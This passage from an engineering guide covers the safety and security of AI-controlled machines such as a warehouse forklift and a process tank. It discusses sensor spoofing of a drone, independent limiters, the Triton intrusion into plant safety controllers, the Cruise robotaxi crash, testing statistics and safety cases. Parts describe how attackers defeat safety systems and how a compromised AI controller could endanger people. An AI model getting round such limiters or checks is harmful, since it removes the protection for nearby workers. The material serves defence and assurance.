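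Tan and colleagues showed the same failure on a real drone. It flew a loop inside a square six metres across, with an ordinary safety filter to keep it from crossing the boundary, while they falsified one of its position readings. When they froze the reading at 2.5 metres from the centre, the drone left the square because the filter's data always placed it half a metre inside. The drone also left when they multiplied the reading by 0.25 or added 1.5 metres to it. In their simulation, neither random noise nor a shift of half a metre had this effect, because the filter's safety buffer absorbed both.

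Their remedy uses two sets of readings. The software works out every position that would fit the drone's recent movements if any one reading were false, then accepts only commands that are safe for all of those positions. If no command is safe for all of them, the drone stops and hovers. With this addition, the drone returned to the square and carried on with its route.

A tank could use a cruder version of the same idea. If one level sensor shows 600 litres free and another shows 100, the limiter uses 100. An attacker who can falsify one sensor can then stop production by making the tank look full, but cannot make it overflow. If the limiter has no reliable outflow reading, it should treat outflow as zero. With 100 litres free, that would cut the highest permitted setpoint from 30 to 5.

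The drone test gives little evidence about how independent real sensors are, because in the flights the second set of readings was a software copy of the first, and the team altered one copy. The method also covers only one false reading at a time. Two satellite receivers side by side would both fail if someone jammed the signal. Sensors that work on different physical principles are better, for example a pressure sensor at the bottom of the tank for the AI system and a float switch near the top for the limiter.

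### What the limiter must not share with the AI

A limiter and an AI system may share more than sensors. An attacker or an ordinary fault can disable both at once through anything they share.

| Shared part | How both could fail together | Separation on the forklift | Separation on the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | One false reading affects the AI's command and the check on it | A second laser scanner, for the limiter alone | A float switch for the limiter alone |
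| Processor | Malicious software delays both | A separate safety controller | A relay wired to the float switch |
| Power | A power failure stops the AI and leaves the limiter unable to act | Brakes that springs apply when the power fails | A valve that a spring closes when the power fails |
| Network | An intruder who reaches the AI also reaches the limiter's settings | No incoming connection from the job server | A direct wire in place of a network link |
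| Update path | One malicious update changes both | A different signing key, and a technician at the truck | A key switch in a locked cabinet |
| Actuator | The jammed part obeys neither | A second braking circuit | A second shut-off valve |

Few machines achieve all of this, and adding a second computer to an old machine may be impractical. In *CyFence*, Longari, Pozone and colleagues (2025) offer a cheaper compromise, which runs the limiter on the same processor as the controller but in a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates from other software. An attacker who takes over the controller cannot alter the limiter. They tested the design on an anti-lock braking controller and found the check fast enough to run on every cycle.

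The protected area contains only the stored inputs and settings, the check on the output, and the rule for what to do when the check fails. Longari and colleagues deliberately leave the controller outside because more code would be harder to verify, especially if the controller were a learned model, and because a way to update the protected area would also be a way to attack it. These are good reasons to keep any limiter small. The design does assume that data from external sensors is genuine, so it protects against a corrupted controller but not a spoofed sensor. A broken processor would also disable both the controller and the limiter.

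A physically separate limiter can still be within an attacker's reach. In 2017, intruders used malware called Triton to get into a petrochemical plant's Triconex safety controllers, which existed to shut the plant down in an emergency. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how they moved from the office network to the plant network and then to the safety system. The malware changed the controllers' built-in software while it was running in memory, which gave the intruders complete remote control. They could have stopped the safety system from acting or made it act unsafely.

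The plant had neglected two barriers. According to Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident*, the safety system was connected to the operations network, against standard practice, and the controller's physical key switch was in "program mode". The intruders therefore had a network route to a controller that was set to accept program changes.

The outcome was due to both luck and good design. Bugs in the malware caused an anomaly, several controllers detected it, and the plant automatically went to a safe state. Investigators then found the intrusion. If the malware had been written more carefully, the intruders might have kept control of the safety system until the plant needed it. CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022), written with the FBI and the US Department of Energy, records that the plant shut down for several days. After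 the shutdown, the intruders broke into a file server to find out how the plant had responded.

The FBI recommends putting safety systems on isolated networks and sending their data out through one-way gateways. The computers that program the safety systems should connect to nothing else. Staff should lock the controllers in cabinets and audit the physical keys, and operators should see an alarm whenever a key switch is in program mode. The alarm is cheap and would have been useful in the 2017 Triton attack. A warehouse can follow most of these recommendations. For instance, the technician should not read email on the laptop that configures the forklift's limiter.

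### Choosing the safe state

The limiter also needs a fallback state to put the machine in. Hobbs and colleagues note that ground vehicles can usually stop, whereas a fixed-wing aircraft has to circle and a spacecraft may need to enter a safe orbit. The driverless car industry calls this state a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term means only that the car has come to a stable stop to reduce the risk of a crash, and that the remaining risk may be far from minimal.

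The Cruise collision of October 2023 shows that a vehicle can cause harm on the way to that condition. The robotaxi hit a pedestrian at about 30 kilometres per hour and stopped 1.78 seconds later. If it had stayed there, the harm would have ended with the impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, it moved again to pull over and dragged the pedestrian about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour.

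Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the software made the car either pull over or stay put, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It misclassified this collision as a side impact, so it directed the car to pull over. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and changed it so that the car would have remained stationary in the same situation.

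The choice of safe state depended on the same perception system that had just lost track of the pedestrian. A much simpler check, for wheel slip, limited the damage. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement and made a front wheel spin, and the car responded by slowing to a stop, without recognising that anyone was there. It might otherwise have gone on for up to 30 metres. Koopman argues that a car that has probably hit someone and then lost track of them should not move again without at least an override from remote staff.

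A stationary car can also endanger people, for example by keeping an ambulance from reaching a patient. The car's sensors cannot detect the people at risk, so a designer who considers only collisions will overlook the danger. Koopman records that even before the collision, numerous incidents had caused tension between Cruise and San Francisco, especially over robotaxis that congested roads or interfered with emergency responders.

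A single safe state is therefore rarely enough, but each extra option creates a decision that the machine can get wrong. It helps to base that decision on things the limiter can measure directly, such as fork height or wheel speed, rather than on the AI's interpretation of the scene.

| Situation | Safe state | What the decision depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Forklift, forks lowered | Brake hard | Fork height |
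| Forklift, load raised | Slow down gently, from a lower speed limit | Fork height |
| Forklift, after any collision | Stay still until a person at the truck releases it | Contact sensor or sudden deceleration |
| Forklift, stopped in front of a fire exit | Stay still; staff move it by hand control | Nothing; it is already still |
| Tank, upstream equipment can stop | Close the inlet | Level |
| Tank, upstream equipment cannot stop | Divert the flow to a spare vessel | Level, and whether the vessel has room |

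The stop after a collision should latch, so that the truck stays stopped even when its sensors show a clear path again. The person who releases it may have to free someone pinned against a rack, so they also need a way to lower the forks and roll the truck clear without the AI. Blocking the fire exit is better prevented, by programming the limiter so that the truck never makes a planned stop there.

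### Two minutes to overflow

Companies often offer human approval in place of a limiter. Whether it works depends mostly on how much time there is to act. Suppose the same kind of AI system runs a much larger tank, with 4 cubic metres of free space. If a bad setpoint makes inflow exceed outflow by 2 cubic metres a minute, the tank overflows in two minutes.

The operator has less time than that. If the inlet valve takes 30 seconds to close, up to 1 more cubic metre may enter as it closes (2 cubic metres a minute for half a minute), so the valve must start closing while at least 1 cubic metre is still free.

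| Time | Free space | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4 m³ | The bad setpoint takes effect |
| 30 s | 3 m³ | A high-level alarm sounds |
| 90 s | 1 m³ | Last moment to start closing the valve |
| 120 s | 0 m³ | The tank overflows if nobody has acted |

The operator has 60 seconds to notice the alarm, decide whether the reading is true, find the right control and use it. Someone sitting at the screen with nothing else to do could manage that. An operator is unlikely to manage it at three in the morning, or when an intruder has already set off 20 other alarms.

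In the robotaxi collision, Cruise's remote staff received a video within seconds and were connected to the car within 5 seconds of the impact. By then the car had been dragging the pedestrian for about 3 seconds, and it stopped without their help 8.8 seconds after the impact. A control-room operator has more time but also more to work out. The plant's owner can measure how long operators take by sounding the alarm unannounced on several shifts. If the slowest operator needs more than 60 seconds, the alarm does not protect against this overflow.

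An automatic trip, which closes the valve when the level reaches a fixed point, does not have this problem. If 3 cubic metres a minute are entering the tank and 1 is leaving, the trip point has to be at least 1 cubic metre below overflow. If the outlet then blocks, that margin is too small, because up to 1.5 cubic metres can enter while the valve closes. An attacker could cause both faults together, so the engineer should calculate the trip point from the full inflow and add an allowance for sensor delay.

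Asking the operator to approve each setpoint before it takes effect removes the time pressure, but it protects less than it seems to. If the AI system proposes a setpoint every five minutes, the operator sees 96 in an eight-hour shift. Nearly all will be fine, and few people will check the last as carefully as the first. The operator and the AI system also rely on the same level reading, so if it is false, a bad setpoint will look sensible. Approval also does nothing about a setpoint that should have changed but didn't. The old setpoint stays in force while the operator decides, and it may be causing the tank to overfill.

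CISA suggests a more selective approach for AI that actively updates control logic, in which a safety threshold, an alternative sensor or a change of state triggers human involvement. On the tank, setpoints from 20 to 40 litres a minute could pass without approval as long as both level sensors agree. A request for 45, or a disagreement between the sensors, would go to the operator. The operator would then see a few requests a shift, each with a reason to look closely, and the automatic trip would remain as a backup for them all.

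### How much control to allow

In its December 2025 guidance, CISA warns that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can produce plausible but false information. Feng and colleagues call for hardware safeguards and limiters that work while the machine is running, because filtering a language model's text does not catch every unsafe action.

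The warning is easy to accept for both example machines, because a float switch and a laser scanner do the job better and cost less. Models have improved a great deal since CISA published the warning, but greater ability alone does not make a model independent of the data it receives or give it a failure rate that an engineer can use in a safety calculation.

CISA advises limiting active control without a human in the loop, citing safety and latency. This advice is more debatable, because latency, the delay between a reading and a response, can also be a reason to take the human out. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016, when an F-16 student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for the student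 to recover. At about the third call, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot would have died if the system had been required to wait for a person to approve the manoeuvre.

The F-16 case supports automatic protection more than it supports learned control, though supporters of faster autonomous control can fairly use it. The system that saved the pilot by acting quickly was a limiter on a human controller. It had one simple manoeuvre to perform, which is right in almost any dive towards the ground. Cruise's car also acted faster than any person could, but it was choosing between manoeuvres based on its assessment of what had happened, and its speed left the remote staff no chance to save the pedestrian from further injury.

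A plant can therefore let an AI system act without approval where an independent limiter works at least as fast as the AI and covers the worst command the AI can give. People then decide who may widen the limits, for how long, and on what evidence. Where no such limiter exists, CISA's caution is right, and a human in the loop helps only if that person has time to act. Neither the AI system nor the operator adequately protects the large tank that has no automatic trip.

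CISA advises pushing data out of the plant without giving AI systems persistent access. This advice is harder to follow when the AI actively controls equipment. If the data has to cross to a business network, CISA recommends one-way transfer and audited staging buffers, which hold the data between the two networks. That suits a maintenance forecast, but the AI system that sets the tank's inflow has to send its setpoint back into the plant.

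The owner can still keep most of the benefit by tightly restricting what the return path can carry. Plant data leaves through a one-way device. The setpoint returns by a separate link that carries a single number, and a small program on the plant's side rejects anything that is not a number in the permitted range or that arrives too often. The limiter then checks each accepted setpoint against the level. An intruder who takes over the AI server can send bad setpoints but cannot use the link to explore the plant or reprogram the controller. Running the AI system inside the plant network would avoid the return link, but it would put a large, frequently updated piece of software on the same network as the equipment it could damage.

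CISA also wants every process that uses AI to be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control. The tank already has its conventional controller, but manual control takes more upkeep. CISA's advisory on the Triton intruders recommends testing manual controls regularly, so that critical functions can continue if the plant has to take its networks offline. An operator who has not set the inflow by hand since the AI system was installed should practise doing so during a quiet period, with the automatic trip in service.

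## Testing the machine and arguing that it is safe and secure enough

The designs for the forklift and the tank depend on figures that still need to be tested on the real equipment, such as how hard the forklift can brake and how long the inlet valve takes to close. Tests can't directly show that a forklift will run for a million hours without a dangerous failure, or that no attacker will find a way in, so the owner also needs an argument that connects the test results to these claims.

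### Five stages of testing

ETSI's standard requires both developers and operators to test, but sets no order for the tests. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* that a physical system needs coordinated checks of its hardware, software, control and interaction with people, in simulation and in the real world. A sensible order starts with tests that cannot hurt anyone and adds real equipment one part at a time.

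| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, on stored images | People the model misses, by clothing, posture and lighting | Whether a miss leads to a collision | Results meet a limit, set beforehand, for every group of images and not just on average |
| Simulation of the truck and warehouse | Collisions in thousands of dangerous situations | Anything the simulator leaves out, such as glare from shrink-wrap | No collisions within the operating limits, and simulated stops match real ones |
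| Hardware in the loop | Delays, overloads and what an intruder can do to the real software | Worn brakes, tipping, and how a real lens or scanner responds | Every injected fault and attack ends in the right safe state, in time |
| Closed site, with dummies | Stopping distance, stability and blind spots | Rare events, and how staff behave around the truck | Stops leave the planned margin with the heaviest load on the worst permitted floor |
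| Limited operation | Everyday surprises and needless stops | Rare failures, and attacks that nobody happens to make | An agreed number of hours, with an explanation for every time the limiter acted |

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the forklift's real controllers sit on a bench, connected to a computer that imitates the sensors and motors. The controllers run as if driving, but nothing moves. This stage would expose the malicious program that delays the forklift's model by 0.3 seconds. A test on stored images would miss it because the model's answers are still correct, and a simulation would show the collision only if someone had thought to add the delay.

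Feng and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly hardware interlocks respond, and how often and how quickly a machine's fallback routine succeeds after testers inject a fault. These figures are more useful than a model's accuracy, but an average can still mislead. If testers freeze a truck's camera feed 200 times and the truck reaches its safe state 199 times, the team should find out what happened the other time before the truck goes to a test site.

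At the closed site, testers can replace the driving model with a short program that commands the machine to drive at full speed toward the nearest dummy. The program stands in for a model that an attacker has taken over, so they can test the limiter without first finding a working attack.

The tank needs a slightly different sequence. Engineers can fill it with water and let the AI system send bad setpoints to test the automatic trip. The AI system can then run in shadow mode for some weeks, recording the setpoints it would have sent while the plant runs without them. Shadow mode is safe, but it can't show how the process would respond to those setpoints, so the first live ones should stay within a narrow range.

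ETSI only recommends that developers share their test findings with operators, so the contract should require developers to share the results of failed tests as well as the final pass.

### Penetration tests on live equipment

In a penetration test, specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission. A mistake that might crash a server on an office network can make equipment move on a plant network.

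Earlier editions of NIST's guide to industrial control system security, SP 800-82, describe two accidents caused by network testing. In one, a simple scan for devices on a network made a nine-foot robotic arm swing through 180 degrees. In the other, testers working on a gas utility's office network strayed into its control system, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours. Forescout's researchers also destroyed one controller, even though they knew what they were doing. Old controllers may handle unexpected messages badly, and even otherwise harmless test traffic can delay a command that has to arrive on time.

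Testers should therefore run intrusive tests on a bench, where they can crash the forklift's controllers as often as they like. On the live system, they can read configurations and listen to traffic without sending any. If they must attack the installed equipment, the owner should first stop production, isolate the energy sources and put someone beside the stop button. After the test, the owner should check every setting before restarting.

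A bench copy may differ from the real plant, for example by lacking an undocumented modem. Someone has to compare the two on site, because a penetration test of the copy could otherwise miss vulnerabilities in the plant.

### Three million hours without a failure

Suppose dangerous failures happen at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−λ*n*). To find the highest rate that a failure-free run leaves plausible, an engineer sets this chance to 5% and solves for λ:

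e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, a failure-free run of that length would happen less than 5% of the time.

The table applies the formula to the highest dangerous failure rate that each of the first three safety integrity levels (SILs) allows for a function in frequent use. The fleet has 100 trucks, each running 5,000 hours a year.

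| Highest rate allowed | Failure-free hours needed | One truck running non-stop | Fleet of 100 trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1: one in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 7 months |
| SIL 2: one in 1 million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 6 years |
| SIL 3: one in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,420 years | 60 years |

A typical trial is far too short. Five trucks running 16 hours a day for 30 days accumulate 2,400 hours, and if no dangerous failure occurs, that supports only the claim that the rate is below one in 800 hours. The trucks may be much safer than that, but the trial doesn't show it. If one dangerous failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the fleet would need about 4.7 million hours in total to support the SIL 2 figure. In practice the engineers would fix the fault, which changes the software, and the count of hours would start again.

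The hours count only if conditions stay the same, including the software, the speeds, the floor and the way people use the aisles. If the manufacturer updates the model every three months, the fleet collects 125,000 hours on each version. That supports a rate of one failure in about 42,000 hours, which is too high even for SIL 1. Simulated hours are cheaper, but they can't reveal a failure whose cause is missing from the simulator.

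The calculation is nearly irrelevant when someone is attacking the machine. Suppose a certain pattern on a pallet makes the model overlook people, and the pattern would appear by chance once in a billion hours. It would almost certainly not appear in three million hours of ordinary work, but an attacker who knows the pattern can print it and use it every day.

Security testers who find no vulnerabilities can report only that the attacks they tried failed. That result is more useful if they also record how long they spent, what access they had and how well they knew the system. A report that says only "No critical vulnerabilities found" could be based on an afternoon with an automated scanner. Details such as "Two specialists with the source code spent six weeks on the limiter" help a reviewer judge how thorough the test was.

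Simple protection is much easier to test. To support a claim that the tank's float switch fails no more than once in 100 uses, engineers need 299 successful trials in a row. A switch that failed once in 100 uses would have just under a 5% chance of passing them all (0.99 to the power of 299). At ten minutes each, the trials take about 50 hours. That is too short to show much about corrosion, so the plant still has to test the switch every year.

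In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) draw the general conclusion that where people need very high confidence, testing alone is not enough, and engineers must also thoroughly understand the internal design of the critical parts. That is possible for a float switch, but the original version of the paper describes near-complete understanding as infeasible for AI and machine learning.

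### A safety case for a compromised forklift

A safety case combines tests with other reasons for confidence. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. An assurance case has the same form but can also cover security or other properties.

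A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "this bridge can carry a 40-tonne lorry". The evidence for it might be a record of a test with a 50-tonne load. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, for example because the lorry's wheels press on the same beams as the test load did. Without the argument, a reader can't tell whether the test was relevant. Evidence can also come from the design, the development process, prior experience or formal analysis, as Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) explain in *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*.

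The claim "a compromised model cannot drive the forklift into a person" is too vague to test. A testable version would be that, within its operating limits, the forklift stops before it touches anyone its limiter's scanner can detect from 4.5 metres away, whatever the driving model commands. Five smaller claims support this version.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The limiter's own scanner detects a person 4.5 metres away in every direction the truck can travel | Scanner data sheet; site tests with dark, leg-sized targets and every type of load |
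| The limiter holds the truck to 2 metres per second, or 1.5 with the forks raised | Tests in which a hostile stand-in for the model demands full speed |
| At those speeds, the truck and a person walking towards it need at most 4.2 metres | Calculation; measured stops with the heaviest load, worn brakes and a wet floor |
| Nothing the model's computer sends can switch off, delay or reprogram the limiter | Wiring drawings; attacks on the bench by independent testers |
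| The limiter fails dangerously no more than once in a million hours | Component failure data; a design review against IEC 61508 |

The 4.2-metre distance is based on the limiter taking 0.2 seconds to react. At 2 metres per second, with braking at 1.5 metres per second squared, the truck travels 1.73 metres and takes 1.53 seconds to stop. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the speed commonly used in machinery safety standards, covers another 2.45 metres. With the forks raised, the truck brakes more gently, at 1 metre per second squared, but it is also moving more slowly, so the total is still just under 4.2 metres.

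In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby advocate deductive steps in such arguments, where the main claim must be true if all the supporting claims are true. Without the speed claim, the step would not be deductive, because the table's claims about the scanner, brakes, separation and reliability could all be true while an attacker drove the truck at 3 metres per second, a speed at which the truck and a walking person need 7.1 metres. A reviewer can find such a gap by asking whether the main claim could be false while every claim below it is true.

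The reliability claim is stated in hours rather than uses because a compromised model may make the limiter act repeatedly. If the model drives the truck at people 20 times an hour, a limiter that fails once in 1,000 uses would fail on average about once every 50 hours. Locking the truck after the limiter intervenes three times in an hour would limit the number of attempts and alert staff that something is wrong.

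The whole case would fail if the limiter relied on the driving model to identify pallets. A forklift has to drive up to pallets, so the limiter must sometimes shrink the area in which it reacts to objects. If the model's output triggers that change, an attacker can make the model report every person as a pallet, and the truck could run someone over even though the limiter was working as designed.

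To answer this, the manufacturer has to show that the limiter determines independently when the area can shrink. It could allow this only when its own sensor detects a marked pick-up bay and the truck is moving below 0.3 metres per second. The evidence would be a test in which the hostile stand-in requests the smaller area in an open aisle and the limiter rejects the request. Someone standing inside a bay could still be crushed against a rack at that speed, so the owner must either keep people out of the bays with a light curtain, which stops the truck when anyone steps through, or exclude the bays from the claim.

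The claim also excludes a person who steps out from behind a rack two metres ahead, because the scanner cannot detect that person from 4.5 metres. The full safety case needs a separate argument for aisle ends, probably based on a lower speed. Stating the exclusion in the claim makes it easy for a reviewer to notice.

Six companies share the work on this forklift, and none of them can write the whole assurance case alone. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes modular cases, in which a manufacturer builds its case on those of its suppliers. The danger is that these cases may rest on conflicting assumptions. If the model maker's case assumes a camera two metres above the floor and the manufacturer mounts it at 1.4 metres, the combined case can be wrong even if each is sound on its own.

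### How far to rely on the model

The main approaches differ in what they cover and in how much they expect of the AI itself.

| Approach | What it covers | Where the AI fits in |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS, University of York | The machine-learning component | Developers build detailed evidence about the model |
| SACE, University of York | The whole autonomous system in its surroundings | The model is one source of hazards among several |
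| UL 4600 | The whole autonomous product, mainly driverless vehicles | The safety case must justify any reliance on machine learning |
| Bloomfield and Rushby's dependability view | The whole system | Simpler, well-understood parts guard the AI, so that little depends on it |

AMLAS has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers produce evidence and fit it into an argument template. Much of the work is turning safety needs into testable requirements. In one of the guidance's examples, a car must identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. To meet this need, the model must draw a box around each pedestrian that is no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit.

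*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and runs in a simulator. The process calls for 34 pieces of safety evidence for a single component working in deliberately narrow conditions. A small forklift manufacturer should consider that workload before deciding to rely on a learned model for protection.

AMLAS takes the safety requirements of the whole machine as given and lists their correctness as an explicit assumption in its argument. If nobody has worked out that the forklift must detect people at 4.5 metres, excellent evidence that its model detects them at 2.5 metres will not show that the forklift is safe. AMLAS also focuses on models trained on labelled data before use, so it is a poor fit for a forklift that keeps learning in use.

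SACE, short for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments, supplies the missing level. It starts with the operating context and the hazardous situations that could arise there, and covers what the machine does when it leaves the conditions its designers planned for. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, also requires a safety case for the whole product. It lists many things the case must consider, but doesn't prescribe any technology or set a pass mark for driving performance. The lists are useful to a forklift manufacturer even though many entries concern public roads.

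In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that an autonomous machine acts on an internal model of its surroundings, and that nobody can assure the accuracy of that model if it is built by learned perception. In their position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they complain that attention is shifting from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", when they think it should shift the other way.

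Their argument holds for the forklift. At 2 metres per second, the truck can safely stop for anything its scanner detects, so the scanner doesn't have to distinguish a person from a box. The fragment above follows their approach, and none of its five claims depends on the driving model being accurate.

The approach is harder to apply when the guard needs to interpret the scene. A delivery van that braked hard for every plastic bag on a motorway would cause collisions, so its guard has to recognise objects, which probably requires another learned model. Developers then need AMLAS-style evidence, even if it is incomplete. The two approaches overlap, since AMLAS allows conventional backup to reduce what developers must prove about the model. A manufacturer should first work out how much protection a simple guard can provide, then use AMLAS for the rest.

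### A certificate for the organisation

Suppliers often offer a certificate as evidence, such as one for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems. These systems are the policies, roles, records and reviews an organisation uses to govern its AI. The certificate shows that an auditor found them in order, but as Surve and colleagues stress in their CEDAR-42001 paper, it does not show that any particular machine is safe or secure.

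Their method keeps the auditor's verdict on each requirement and adds information about the machine. An assessor answers 159 questions drawn from the standard. For each, the assessor records which part of the machine the evidence concerns and scores the practice from 0 to 4 on five points: whether people can trace it, carry it out, monitor it, improve it and coordinate it with other parts of the system. Software then compares the result with a target based on the possible physical consequences and recommends what to do next.

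The paper tests its method on Meridian Robotics, an invented company that makes and runs mobile robots, using a full set of records written for the test. Meridian met 143 of the 159 requirements (89.9%). Only 49 of those 143 practices (34.3%) reached the paper's "high assurance" category, which depends on the scores for monitoring, improvement and coordination. Under four other definitions of high assurance, the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%.

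These percentages are not evidence about real companies, because the same people invented the company, its records and the scale. They also did not test whether different assessors would reach the same scores. Meridian had seven major failures to conform, which an auditor would normally expect it to correct before receiving a certificate. The split of questions may be more informative than the percentages, since 127 of the 159 concerned the organisation as a whole and 32 covered the robots, including their sensing, software, control and human supervision.

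Surve and colleagues also applied the method to the Cruise collision. The public record was enough to answer 51 questions, and 50 of the answers were failures to conform, which is unsurprising because investigators write about what went wrong. The exercise is more useful for showing that an ordinary audit result leaves out what kind of fix each failure needs. Cruise communicated poorly about the collision, and its car wrongly pulled over. Both count as major failures, but the first calls for new reporting procedures and the second for new control software.

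A high score in this scheme shows only how well an organisation runs its practices. The method is meant to show where someone should attack controllers and measure a machine's behaviour, but it does not include those tests. A forklift buyer can take a certificate as a reason to expect good records, and then ask for the records of the stopping tests.

### What ETSI's conformance assessment covers

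ETSI is preparing a companion to EN 304 223 called TS 104 216, *Conformance assessment for AI*. EN 304 223 describes it as guidance on how to evaluate and validate AI systems against the standard's provisions. An organisation can conform to the standard without using this guidance. In January 2026, techUK described it as still in development, and no published version seems to have followed. Until one does, a supplier who advertises "ETSI-assessed" AI should explain who did the assessment and how.

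An assessment against the provisions covers only what they address. The forklift's manufacturer must have tested the truck as part of a security assessment, but no provision requires testing it while it is moving. The standard recommends evaluating a model's outputs to check whether people could use them to reverse-engineer the model or gain unintended influence over the system.

ETSI's committee has treated functional safety as separate work. In *A view from ETSI TC SAI* (Cadzow, 2025), the committee's chair listed its proposals, including a report on what AI developers should do to keep their products functionally safe after deployment.

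Another ETSI specification, TS 104 008, has a wider scope. ETSI (2026) presents it as a method for continuous, automated assessment of quality, safety, security, transparency and governance, because occasional audits no longer suffice for AI systems that keep changing. The method suits evidence that a computer can collect. For example, software can check every hour that the forklift is running the model that passed its tests, but a person still has to measure the brakes.

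### Signs of a paper exercise

Surve and colleagues planted several weaknesses in Meridian's records that a reviewer could look for in a real company. Meridian had marked some controls on its list as implemented but had no record of anyone using them. It had left the robots' communication network out of the management system, although that network carried the stop messages. It had not fully checked a perception model bought from a supplier.

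Other signs appear in the safety case and the test reports:

- The claims contain no speeds, distances, loads or times, so no test could contradict them.
- The case contains no counterarguments, or only ones that are easy to answer.
- The test reports describe an older software version than the one on the machine.
- Every test passed the first time, and nobody changed the design as a result.
- The tests used an empty truck on a dry floor, while the warehouse runs loaded trucks through a wet loading bay.
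- The security report gives a verdict but not the testers' time, access or methods.
- A very low failure rate rests on a few weeks of trials.
- The people who operate the machine have never seen the case and don't recognise the limits in it.

A machine with sparse paperwork may still be safe. Meridian had an independent emergency stop and validated stopping distances despite its poor AI records, and the same may be true of a small manufacturer. A reviewer with one day on site can choose one important claim, trace it to the original measurements, and ask the team to repeat one of the tests with a dummy in the aisle.

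## Updating, monitoring and responding after deployment

The test results and safety case apply to the forklift as it was when engineers tested it. After that, researchers find new flaws, the supplier changes the software, and the warehouse changes. The owner has to keep the forklift safe without repeating the assurance work every week.

### Prompt patches and validated behaviour

IT departments try to install security patches quickly, because attackers can compare the patched software with the old version, find the flaw and use it against anyone who hasn't updated. Safety engineers prefer to leave software alone, because a forklift's stopping test is evidence only about the software version tested, and an untested patch may lengthen the stopping distance.

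The ETSI standard requires security patching but only recommends repeating security tests after a major update. Under provision 5.4.1-1, developers "shall provide security updates and patches, where possible", and system operators "shall deliver these updates and patches to End-users". Provision 5.4.1-2 recommends that developers treat major updates "as though a new version of a model has been developed" and repeat their security testing and evaluation.

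Neither provision sets a deadline for installation, so an operator can spend six weeks testing a patch and still comply if they protect the machine in the meantime. The word "major" is harder to apply because the standard does not define it. A programmer would consider a patch of a few lines minor, but if it adds 0.2 seconds to the forklift's response, it could endanger someone standing in the aisle. The owner should count an update as major if it could change what the machine senses, how quickly it reacts or how it moves.

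The IET warned that updates "can contain malicious codes" and gave the example of an attacker who breaks into a software company and adds a backdoor to an update that customers are forced to install.

An update can also cause a hazard without an attacker. The news site Electrek reported that Jeep sent an over-the-air update to its Wrangler 4xe hybrids on 10 October 2025, and some drivers suddenly lost power on the road. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), which the manufacturer filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, traces the problem to incomplete communication between the car's telematics unit, which handles its mobile connection, and the processor that controls the hybrid drive. The processor could reset while the car was moving.

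The recall covered 24,238 vehicles. The manufacturer opened its investigation four days after the update, on the same day the regulator called about more than 200 complaints. The manufacturer knew of no crashes or injuries. The faulty software was in the telematics unit, so testing only that unit might not have revealed the loss of power.

### A serious flaw and a six-week wait

Suppose a researcher finds that a crafted message on the forklift's internal network can shorten the range of the limiter's scanner from 4.5 metres to 3. The fix changes the scanner's software, and the manufacturer needs six weeks to repeat the tests. The finding disproves the safety case's claim that nothing the model's computer sends can reprogram the limiter, so the owner can't keep operating the forklift as before while waiting for the fix.

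Whoever has authority over the truck's limits and patches can work through the options in this order:

1. Establish the worst movement the flaw could cause. If nobody knows, stop the truck until somebody does.
2. Isolate the truck or disable the affected function, if that closes every route to the flaw.
3. If a route remains open, tighten the operating limits until even the worst case is safe.
4. If no workable limit is low enough, keep the truck stopped until the patch has passed its tests.
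5. Patch early only if the other measures fail and stopping would itself endanger people.

| Option | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the machine | Quick, reversible, and needs no new software | Does not keep out malicious code already on the machine, or someone standing beside it |
| Disable the function | Removes the way in while the rest keeps working | Other functions may depend on it |
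| Tighten the limits | Work continues, and existing tests may already cover the lower limits | Useless if the flaw also lets an attacker change the limits |
| Stop the machine | Prevents dangerous movement without relying on the flawed software | Lost work, and some processes can't stop safely |
| Patch early | Removes the flaw itself | May introduce a new hazard, possibly on every machine at once |

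Disconnecting the forklift from its job server would keep out a remote intruder, but a malicious program already on the forklift could still send the message. Unplugging the cable from the scanner's settings port would block that program too. If that cable also carries the scanner's stop signal, it has to stay connected, and the owner has to consider running the forklift at a lower speed.

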